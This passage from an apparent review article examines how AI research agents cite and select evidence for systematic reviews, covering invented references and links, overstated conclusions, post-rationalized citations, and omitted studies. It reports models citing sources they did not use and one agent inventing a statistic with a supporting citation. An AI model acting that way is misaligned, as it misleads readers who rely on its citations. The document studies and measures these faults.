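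If the experts' citations are about as accurate as OpenScholar's, their answers would also score only about 40 to 55 on this measure. That would make the measure far stricter than the audits of human articles, which find errors in about 17% of quotations. Asai and colleagues think their scoring may be too strict, because a sentence without a citation is often supported by a source cited next to it. The preference results are good evidence that scientists find OpenScholar's answers useful, but they do not show that its citations are as accurate as the experts'.

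### Invented references

OpenScholar has a much clearer advantage in avoiding invented papers. Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. OpenScholar invented none, because it cites only papers it has retrieved.

AI search tools can still invent references when asked for long lists. In a cardiology test from July 2026, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented a reference when the researchers asked for up to ten. When they asked for more, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh on a list. Someone preparing a systematic review wants every eligible study, so they would request a long list.

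*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web links instead of papers, using links from ten models and agents. It classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page, and as stale if it did. The share of links that were invented ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode. The share that were dead, whether invented or stale, ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%.

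Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links at a higher rate than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and the difference comes entirely from Gemini. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search.

A second test covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2,177 questions from 32 academic fields. Overall, 8.2% of the links were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 17.4% in health and medicine, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

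Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, but the true rates could also be lower, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. A model can also give the correct title of a real paper with an invented link, so these rates are not comparable with the one invented reference in about 24,000 that Topaz and colleagues found by searching for titles.

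Automated audits can also create the errors they are meant to detect. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced to a source. That figure was later withdrawn because the audit software had damaged identifiers and mistaken pieces of tables for references when it read the PDFs. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a better design, which measures how many references had no match before language models existed, treats that as the normal level of error, and attributes only the increase to the models. A fair test of machine-written links would likewise run the same check on links from human authors.

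Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it, but most of those pages turned out to be live.

A working link can still lead to poor evidence. In the same study, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit. A forum post may support a statement word for word and pass every citation check, yet no systematic reviewer would include it as a study. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the statement to the source's reliability.

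### Overstated conclusions in newer models

The most recent audit covers newer models but measures a different error. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) asked in October whether a report's conclusions are stronger than its cited sources allow. For each main conclusion, one LLM agent collected supporting evidence from all the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as a material overstatement, and 4 or more as a severe one. The table gives results for the largest of the four question sets, with 63 to 65 reports for each system.

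| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

In one severe case, a report concluded that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem, although the evidence showed only that it reduces the problem. DR Tulu, with 61%, continues the work on OpenScholar, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a statement from Ai2, which helped develop both.

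Human annotators only partly confirmed the judge's scores. Two annotators each scored 73 conclusions, and one agreed with 62% of the material overstatements that the judge had flagged. If that share applied to GPT Luna, an annotator would confirm about 18 of its 29 percentage points, but might also flag conclusions that the judge had passed. The judge also saw only the documents that each report cited, so a report that left out every unfavorable trial could score well.

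The systems rarely opened the pages they cited. GPT Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, GPT Luna relied almost entirely on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match each conclusion to the evidence. Material overstatements fell from 29% to 12% for GPT Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had much less effect.

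Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within a single system the correlation between the number of documents in a report and overstatement was only 0.03. This is some evidence against the overload explanation, although overstating a conclusion is a different error from attaching a fact to the wrong source. The audit gives no pass rate for individual citations, so it does not show whether these models have improved on the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found.

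### Machine and human authors compared

Baethge and Jergas's figure of 16.9% for human authors includes secondary errors (citing a paper that only repeats a finding), which would normally pass the audits of machine-written reports. About 16% of quotations contain major or minor errors, the closest human counterpart to a failed fact check.

The machine failure rates below are all higher than the human rate. The last column shows what share of the recorded failures would have to be auditing mistakes for the machine's true rate to equal the human rate.

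| Writer | Failure rate | Failures that would have to be auditing mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human authors of medical articles | 16% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| GPT-4o with web search, medical questions | 30% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61% | 74% |

Auditing mistakes could plausibly account for a third of the failures. In the audit of overstated conclusions, a person disagreed with 38% of the judge's flags. If the judge was wrong about the same share of failures here, the failure rate would fall to 14% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 19% for GPT-4o, but only to 32% for GPT-5.4. This calculation ignores unsupported statements that the judge passed, and overstatement is probably harder to judge than a date or a number. Still, it suggests that the best models may be close to human authors and that many others are not.

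The counting method probably makes the machines look worse. Human auditors also count by statement, but they can use context to tell which statement a citation supports. Onweller's software applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it. Checking each source separately also penalizes sentences that combine findings from several papers.

Differences in strictness are harder to adjust for. Human auditors count major errors separately from minor ones and put the major error rate at 8.0%, while a pass-or-fail check treats a wrong year and a reversed result as the same failure. None of the machine rates in the table can therefore be compared with the 8.0%, although major errors matter most to a reader.

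Human auditors compared each quotation with the original paper, whereas an automated audit may receive only an abstract or a login page. In Rao's test on academic questions, sites blocked the software on 6.6% to 17.0% of links, mostly at academic publishers. An audit can mark a correct citation as a failure if the page is blocked or incomplete. This problem would be worst for medical reports, which should cite academic publishers.

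Differences between the documents could bias the comparison in either direction. Most of the human figures come from published research articles, which authors revise and peer reviewers read. The machine reports are unedited, so human first drafts would be a fairer comparison and might contain more errors. But Onweller's questions covered general topics and were answered from the open web. Models might do worse on clinical trials, where a statement often depends on a particular outcome, time point and group of patients.

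Human error rates also vary widely. Baethge and Jergas predict that a new audit of human-written articles would find an error rate between 5% and 46%. All 11 proprietary models in Onweller's test had failure rates above the human average, but six were within that range.

A fair comparison would have people and models write the same kind of text on the same medical questions. Auditors who did not know who or what wrote each text would then check its citations against the full papers, using the same definitions of major and minor errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between major error rates of 8% and 12%, they would need about 880 citations from each group, and more if errors cluster within reports.

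No one appears to have published a test in medicine that compares the citation accuracy of human and machine writing on the same measure. Asai's team had expert and machine answers to the same 108 questions, which would have suited such a test, but the experts rated other qualities. Auditors could make the comparison in computer science with DeepScholar-Bench, which has 63 human-written sections from papers and model-written sections for the same papers.

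Singha Roy and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models for overgeneralization on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broader conclusions than the original text. The models were given the texts, so failed searches and blocked pages cannot explain the difference.

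## Experiments on whether a model used the source it cites

Citation audits test whether a source supports a statement, not whether the model took the statement from it. On the antidepressant question, a model could write a relapse figure it learned in training and then cite a retrieved trial that happens to report the same figure.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on it.

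Citations in a systematic review serve as an audit trail. Readers use them to trace a result back to the trial that supplied it, and reviewers use them to find every statement they must correct if a journal retracts a trial. Unfaithful citations are unreliable for both purposes. If reviewers removed the retracted trial and ran the system again, the model could write the same sentence and cite a different trial. A conclusion that cites three trials might also come from a single old review article in the training data.

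A human author can also cite a paper without reading it, by copying a claim and its reference from another paper. Audits of human quotations cannot detect this when the copied claim is correct, so they don't provide a human rate to compare with the models' rate. Systematic reviewers, however, fill in an extraction form for each study, which is some evidence that they read it.

Wallat and colleagues point out that when a system writes first and looks for sources afterward, its citations are unfaithful by design. The experiments below test models that receive the documents before they write.

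### Planting words in another passage

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, use a simple test with three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
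3. They run the model again with the same instructions and check whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

One test question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor. Passage 4 summarized the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still available.

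The moved citation shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken it from passage 1 both times. A citation that stays in place also doesn't prove that the model used the source.

### The figure of 57%

Wallat and colleagues devised the planting experiment and ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The questions were real user queries that Wikipedia can answer. The team planted short phrases from the model's answers in three kinds of passage.

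| Passage that received the phrase | Reruns | Reruns that repeated the statement | Altered passage cited for it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Already cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in the most favorable setting, among reruns that repeated the original statement, so it does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. As a share of all 702 reruns, it is 39%.

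Command R+ could also cite several passages for one statement, and averaged three. When asked about the film *Rocky*, it kept its two original citations and added a speech by Richard Nixon in which the team had planted the actor's name. Adding an irrelevant citation is a milder fault than replacing a good citation with a bad one. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their model had to choose between passages, which may partly explain their lower rates.

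### What the control changes

A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which this happens:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

Wallat's team reported only the first term. The table shows how much the second term matters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, the question set that both teams used.

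| Passage that received the words | What counts as a citation | With planting | Without planting | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrieved but not cited | For the same sentence | 14.0% | 0% | 14.0 points |
| Swapped in from another question | For the same sentence | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |
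| Already cited for another sentence | For the same sentence | 13.0% | 0% | 13.0 points |

The researchers chose passages that the answer already cited, so the rate without planting was 100% by construction. Compared with that control, the 84.1% is not evidence of very frequent post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the same sentence gives a meaningful rate of 13.0%, though from just 69 cases.

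For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control is zero for a different reason. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and Khan and Bhuyan set the model to give the same output for the same input, so it again leaves the passage uncited. They had to measure the control for passages from other questions. Across four models and four question sets, the models cited such a passage without planted words in 17 of 7,625 cases.

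These results suggest that a control would barely change Wallat's 12% for random passages. The 57% would also be unchanged if Command R+ gave identical citations when rerun with nothing changed, but Wallat and colleagues did not report such a test. The 55% is less vulnerable to this problem than the 84.1% because they counted only citations for the selected statement.

### Training that rewards correct answers

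Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers, and in one case also steps in the search, but never the choice of citation. All four models received the same retrieved passages for each question. The table gives attributable rates for passages that the model had not cited before.

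| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The researchers put the original model's rate at about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. That fits the results on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in 11, and the three sets together give about one in eight. The much lower rate on RAGTruth may come from its web text or its longer answers, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

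None of the agents clearly improved on the original model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. However, smaller improvements remain possible because the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, which on Natural Questions would mean halving the rate. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searching, so the results may not apply to normal use.

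Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that every moved citation could have another explanation. After planting, the altered passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

### Changing a fact in the passages

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value must have used the passages, while one that still gives the original value must have relied on memory.

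The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, relied on memory in 1.2% of its answers, and the share rose to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, so size is not the only factor. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the statements from memory still had a citation.

The result also depends on how implausible the false date is. The 14-billion-parameter model relied on memory in 8.5% of cases when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Some of its answers from memory may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about an absurd date. In another 140 cases, the model gave the date from the passage, added the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong, as a careful reviewer would. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as using the passages. If they didn't, the model's reliance on memory would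 be 20% instead of 13.3%.

Automated support checks could not identify the statements that came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a small language model that checks whether a passage supports a statement scored 0.53 on the cited passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, in which the answering model picks a source that agrees with its answer. But in their test the cited passage no longer contained the stated value, so a competent checker should have noticed the mismatch. In normal use, the passage may agree with the remembered answer, and then even a perfect support check could not reveal that the answer came from memory.

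The best of ten detection methods compared the model's word probabilities with and without the passages at the point where the disputed value appears. It averaged 0.79 on the same scale, which Abbas and colleagues consider too inaccurate to act on.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to find which of them switched the citation on or off.

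For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", an important signal arose at the word "Uganda", which appeared in both the document and the question. Changing the signal at that word in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The signal at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive. van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with answering. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they have not shown that the two processes are separate.

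If larger models use the same shortcut, it would work badly in a systematic review. Nearly every trial retrieved for the antidepressant question names the same drugs and disease, so matching names would not identify the trial that supplied a relapse rate.

A citation can be correct even when the model draws on memory. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, that wrote reports from up to 15 documents. The parts of the network that hold stored knowledge tended to be more active when a citation was correct. The researchers suggest that the models may use this knowledge to check what they read. However, the study's labels record only whether the source supports the statement, not whether the model used the source.

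Asking a model which source it used is also unreliable. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had most affected its answer to each of 200 yes-or-no questions, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model named the right document for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents, the average number per question. The documents barely shifted this model's answers, so the most influential one may often have had only slightly more effect than the others.

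A source can also influence a model's answer without affecting its written reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a test of a small forecasting model that reads news articles. In 460 cases, removing one article changed the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of them (23%) the model's written reasoning did not change.

### Tracing errors through a deep research system

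In a deep research system, the agent that writes the final report may work from other agents' notes without ever seeing the original sources. In an August 2026 study, Hirsch and colleagues traced each error in AI-Q's reports back through these notes and found that 84.7% of the errors arose with the orchestrator.

The trace starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. An LLM judge compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator received. The trace ends there if the notes do not support the sentence, or if the orchestrator dropped a citation or relied on an uncited note. Otherwise, the judge repeats the comparison for the agent that wrote the relevant note, and continues this way until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

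The trace stops at the first error it finds, so it may understate mistakes made earlier. AI-Q's researcher agents made errors in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, but the trace attributed only 14.8% of the errors in final reports to them. Some of their incorrect sentences never reached the report. To others, the orchestrator may have added its own error, which the trace would have counted instead of the researcher agents' error.

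MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes instead of the sources. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, often invented a statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

Giving AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes raised the share of citations that support their statements from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors are 3.0 and 2.0 points, so chance may explain some of the difference. Writing from excerpts also makes a report easier to audit, but it does not guarantee faithfulness in Wallat's sense, which requires that the model actually used the source it cites. Hirsch and colleagues test whether an agent's input supports its output, and an agent could pass that test by writing a figure from memory that happens to appear in its input.

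### Applying these results to trial reports

None of these experiments tested a frontier model reading trial reports. The planting and fact-changing tests used old models with 0.5 to 104 billion parameters, and mostly gave them short passages and simple factual questions. A trial report is much longer and may give the same outcome at several time points, so a model has more chances to confuse one result with another.

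The rates could be higher for reviews, because reliance on memory rose with size among the Qwen models and a frontier model has probably learned the results of many famous trials. They could also be lower, because a model's training data cannot include the results of a trial published after its training, and larger models may be more likely to report a conflict between a source and their memory, as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did.

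To test a model used for systematic reviews, researchers could change a trial's relapse rate from 24% to 31%, for example, and check whether the model's summary changes with it. They would need to rerun the model on the original report to measure how much its answers vary between runs. The false figure should be plausible and has to replace the real one in the abstract, text and tables. When Abbas and colleagues first ran their test, they left the passage titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the model's apparent reliance on memory.

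## Experiments on which studies are left out

A citation audit checks only the sentences in a report, so every citation can be correct and faithful even if the report omits half of the eligible trials. Citation recall, which Asai and colleagues measured for OpenScholar, doesn't detect these omissions either, because it measures how many of the report's sentences are supported, not how many of the eligible studies it includes. To detect an omission, an auditor needs a separate list of the eligible studies.

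Readers without such a list may not notice the gap. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026), experts gave every AI-written literature review at least a good mark, although the reviews left out influential studies.

### Three points of loss

The search may fail to retrieve a study, the model may not select it from the results, or the model may select it but leave it out of the report. These losses compound, and the report can also omit findings from the studies it includes, as happened in SciLitBench.

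Xie and colleagues built MetaSyn, released in June 2026, to locate these losses. About 50 annotators screened 34,375 candidate articles from Nature Portfolio journals and kept 422 meta-analyses with a complete, readable list of included studies. The team searched PubMed for the listed titles and combined the matches with many similar articles that the original reviewers had not included, creating a shared collection of 140,585 articles. They used 86 of the reviews for testing. Each system received the review question and its PICO elements and had to write a report that named the included articles and stated a conclusion. The team removed the published review from the search results so that no system could copy its list.

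For each review, let G be the set of reference articles, P the articles that the system retrieved, and L the articles that its report names. Then

retrieval sensitivity = |P ∩ G| / |G|

inclusion sensitivity = |L ∩ G| / |G|

inclusion precision = |L ∩ G| / |L|

where the vertical bars mean the number of articles in a set and ∩ means the articles that two sets share. Xie and colleagues calculated each measure for every review and then averaged over the 86.

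In the simplest systems, a search engine that the team had trained on the other reviews supplied the top 200 titles and abstracts, and a language model wrote the report in a single call. ProtoMA, the team's own staged system, screened the articles before writing. GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research are deep research agents. ProtoMA and these two agents all used GPT-5.4.

| System | Never retrieved | Retrieved but not listed | Listed in the report | Average list length |
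|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one pass | 8.3% | 40.5% | 51.2% | 12.6 |
| GLM-5.1, one pass | 8.3% | 40.7% | 51.0% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one pass | 8.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% | 10.2 |
| ProtoMA | 20.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 9.3 |
| GPT-Researcher | 27.7% | 42.0% | 30.3% | 5.5 |

Open Deep Research did worst, listing 27.2% of the reference articles in reports that named 4.5 articles on average.

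All five systems in the table lost between 40% and 43% of the reference articles after retrieving them. GPT-Researcher's search missed far more of them than the one-pass search because it kept returning the same articles. On a subset of 12 reviews, its 13 searches per review returned 260 results but only 48 different articles.

Most of the articles the systems listed were correct, with precision between 71% and 77% for the one-pass systems and the two agents. Someone who spot-checked a report's list would therefore find little wrong with it. The systems also missed a larger share of articles in large reviews. GPT-5.4 listed 8.5 of the 19.5 reference articles in an average review, or 44%. Its average score was higher, at 48.4%, because that score gives small and large reviews equal weight.

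### What happened with a perfect search

Xie and colleagues then improved the search artificially without changing the model or the prompts. In one run, the search engine placed the reference articles first and filled the remaining places with its usual results. In another, the one-pass system received only the reference articles.

| Articles supplied | One pass: retrieved | One pass: listed | GPT-Researcher: retrieved | GPT-Researcher: listed |
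|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual search results | 91.7% | 48.4% | 72.3% | 30.3% |
| Reference articles first | 100% | 48.6% | 93.6% | 48.8% |
| Reference articles only | 100% | 48.0% | | |

The search cannot explain the one-pass system's omissions, because the model had every reference article. Irrelevant articles cannot have crowded out the relevant ones either, because the last run had no irrelevant articles. The order of the articles made almost no difference. That leaves the model's own selection and reporting. Eight of the 86 reports in the last run named no included articles, but even without those eight the average would be only 53%.

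GPT-Researcher did benefit from a better search. Finding more of the reference articles would have raised its score from 30% to about 38% even if it had kept the same share of those it found, about 41%. The rest of the increase came from keeping a larger share, 51%, perhaps because each search returned fewer irrelevant articles. Both systems use GPT-5.4, and both ended up listing just under half of the reference articles.

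A limit on list length is not a good explanation either, because the prompts set no maximum. Xie and colleagues also tried a rule that lists the first 12 articles without using a language model. When they placed the reference articles first, this rule listed 74.4% of them at a precision of 79.6%, compared with 48.6% and 77.0% for GPT-5.4. That ordering gives the rule an unfair advantage, but the result shows that lists of about this length could have covered far more of the evidence.

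The experiment cannot distinguish between articles lost at the last two stages of the one-pass system. GPT-5.4 may have judged half the articles ineligible, or it may have accepted them but not named them all, and these failures need different remedies.

### How far the result can be trusted

The score counts only the articles that a report names, so it would miss any that the model took into account in its conclusion but didn't list. This limitation hardly matters for a systematic review, because PRISMA requires a full list.

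A more serious problem is that the one-pass systems were given only titles, years and abstracts. An abstract often leaves out the comparison group or the length of follow-up, and the original reviewers decided from the full text. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been right to treat some of the articles as doubtful. If strict criteria were the main cause of the omissions, though, withholding them should have helped. GPT-Researcher listed more reference articles when it had to write its own criteria (35.8% instead of 30.3%, with lower precision), but the one-pass system's score hardly changed, at 47.4%. An instruction to keep doubtful articles might help more, since it raised sensitivity in the screening test by Sanghera and colleagues.

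The reference sets are also incomplete. Xie and colleagues found PubMed records for an average of 68% of the titles listed in the test reviews. If a system lists an eligible article that has no match, it counts as an error, so the true precision may be higher. The effect on sensitivity is harder to predict, because the unmatched studies include conference papers and trial registrations, which may be easier or harder for a model to judge. The published lists also contain human mistakes, but reviewers' error rates are much too low to explain a loss of half the articles.

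ProtoMA's poor result shows that its method of screening each article explicitly did not help, but provides little evidence about explicit screening with complete abstracts. ProtoMA accepted 49.0% of the reference articles it had retrieved, about the same as the 51.0% that GPT-5.4 kept in one pass. However, it cut every abstract to 500 characters for screening, or roughly 80 words, which often cover just the background and the aim, without the comparison or the outcome. It also wrote its own criteria, whereas the other systems received the original ones.

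### Missing studies and the direction of the conclusion

Xie and colleagues also classified the direction of each conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, counting null results as mixed. GPT-5.5 identified the direction of the conclusion in each report, and its comparisons of reports agreed with those of human annotators 91% of the time. Across the 12 combinations of system and search engine, the reports matched the published direction in 51% to 62% of reviews.

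Reports that listed more of the reference articles did not have more accurate conclusions. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched from a keyword search to the trained search engine, it listed 51.2% of the reference articles instead of 45.4%, but the number of matching conclusions fell from 51 to 44 out of 86. With only 86 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for 44 matches is about 41% to 61%, so most of the differences between systems could be chance. The low scores could come from missing studies or from poor reasoning about the studies that were included. Scoring the conclusions from the run with only the reference articles would not show which, because those reports still left out half of the articles.

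How well a report was organized did not indicate how complete it was. GPT-Researcher's reports scored 4.07 out of 5 for organization, while GPT-5.4's one-pass reports scored 2.65 but named more of the evidence. They also covered more of the published reviews' key findings than any other system's reports, but still only 35.8%.

### Whether an LLM judge notices missing evidence

Another model might catch omissions that people cannot easily spot. In May 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tested this with 14 LLM judges in *Time to REFLECT*. They took reports and work logs from deep research agents and planted one error in a copy of each, making 472 pairs. A judge scored the two versions separately and passed only if it gave the original a higher score. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that detected no difference would usually pass well below 50% of the time.

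In 36 of the pairs, the planted error removed relevant evidence from an agent's reasoning. For example, one agent had noted two findings on how a stimulating environment affects brain inflammation in mice, and the edited version kept only the remark that more evidence was needed. In another 28 pairs, the error removed the supporting details from a claim in the final report. That is closer to an unsupported statement than to a missing study, because a reader can still see the claim and question it.

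No judge was reliable. The best overall scores were 45.7% for reasoning errors, 54.5% for tool-use errors and 47.5% for report errors. The results tables group removed evidence in the reasoning with invented evidence. On those 71 pairs, the best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, passed 38.0%, while GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 21.1%. Even if all 27 of GPT-OSS-120B's passes were on removed evidence, it would have missed a quarter of those cases.

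Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's score on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and the REFLECT team list removed evidence among the errors this method helps reveal. In their test, however, the judge was scoring the edited passage itself, and a trial that was never in the report leaves no passage to score.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the same weakness in medical notes. Their lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. They gave LLM judges the transcript of a consultation and a note in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. The judges scored the correct version of the note higher than the flawed one in 79% to 94% of cases with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of cases with a missing fact. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give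 50%.

Fox and colleagues' proposed explanation is that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to examine. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had found similar results in *AbsenceBench*, using simpler material and older models. In one task, they showed models a complete poem and a copy with lines missing, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged only 71% across poems, number sequences and computer code, whereas three models asked to spot inserted lines in poems scored nearly 100%. Scores rose by 36% on average when the researchers marked where each line was missing.

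Fox and colleagues had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, so that there would be something to examine.

| Method | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best ordinary scoring prompt | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate list, then a check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list clearly helped, but the better method still missed 63% of the incomplete notes. Some of the gain may have come from extra reasoning, which the researchers had switched off for the ordinary prompts. When they gave one of those prompts to a Gemini model that could not run without reasoning, it flagged 19% to 21% of the incomplete notes and at most 4% of the complete ones, close to the separate list's results. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues describe, doctors checking AI-drafted messages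 to patients also missed most omissions, catching only a quarter to a third, but they caught about the same share of factual errors.

### Whether a row for every article would help

A retrieval-grounded model could be required to fill in a table that lists every article it retrieved, with its decision on each and the reason. The rows would work like the markers in AbsenceBench. Simple software could find missing rows, and a person or an LLM judge could check each rejection against the protocol. Reviewers already have to do something similar for the reports they exclude at full text.

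Such a table would prevent the third kind of loss, in which a model selects an article and then fails to report it. ProtoMA recorded a decision for every article, and its final list included every article it accepted. The table would not necessarily prevent the second kind of loss, because it would record mistaken rejections without correcting them. ProtoMA still rejected half of the reference articles it had retrieved.

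Other evidence suggests that separate decisions could also improve selection. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 found more of the eligible records when it received them in smaller files. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a staged system that gives reasons for its decisions. The system included five of the seven studies from a published meta-analysis (71%), but the small sample makes this estimate imprecise (95% confidence interval 36% to 92%).

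Some evidence also suggests that models don't drop articles simply because there are many. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports pilot runs for an experiment on citation choice in which models given 30 papers and no citation limit cited 22 to 27 of them. These models had no eligibility criteria to apply, so their high citation rate suggests that GPT-5.4 left out half the articles in MetaSyn mainly because it judged them ineligible. If so, a table would make its mistakes much easier to find but might not make them much rarer.

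Nobody appears to have directly tested why GPT-5.4 left out articles in the MetaSyn run. The simplest test would be to repeat the run with only the reference articles and require a table row for each. If GPT-5.4 then listed nearly all of them, it had been dropping articles as it wrote. If it still listed about half, the reasons in the table would show which criteria it had misapplied.

### Which kinds of study disappear

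Random omissions would mostly make a review less precise, but omissions that depend on a study's results would bias it. The most important question is therefore whether models drop trials that found no effect. There are arguments that they do, but little direct evidence.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI research tools amplify the literature's bias toward positive results. Chauhan multiplies factors of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation, and concludes that a typical system makes the bias 2.18 times as large. These factors are rounded guesses based on research into human publishing and other uses of language models, and nobody measured them on a system that writes reviews. The argument about retrieval is still plausible, because authors are less likely to mention negative findings in the title or abstract, where most search engines look.

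*When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) describes a related problem that arises even if a system leaves out no studies. When published studies lean toward positive results, a system that doesn't account for publication bias moves closer to concluding "beneficial" with every batch of papers it adds. The researchers left harmful effects out of their main test because abstracts rarely explain how a harm arises, and accuracy on them was only 28% even in a best-case version of the task. A review tool that reads only abstracts would therefore be particularly likely to miss harms.

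Researchers could test for this bias by giving a model two versions of the same abstract, one reporting a benefit and the other no difference. They could then compare how often the model includes each version. They could also use MetaSyn's reference sets to check whether the trials the systems left out had smaller effects than the ones the systems listed.

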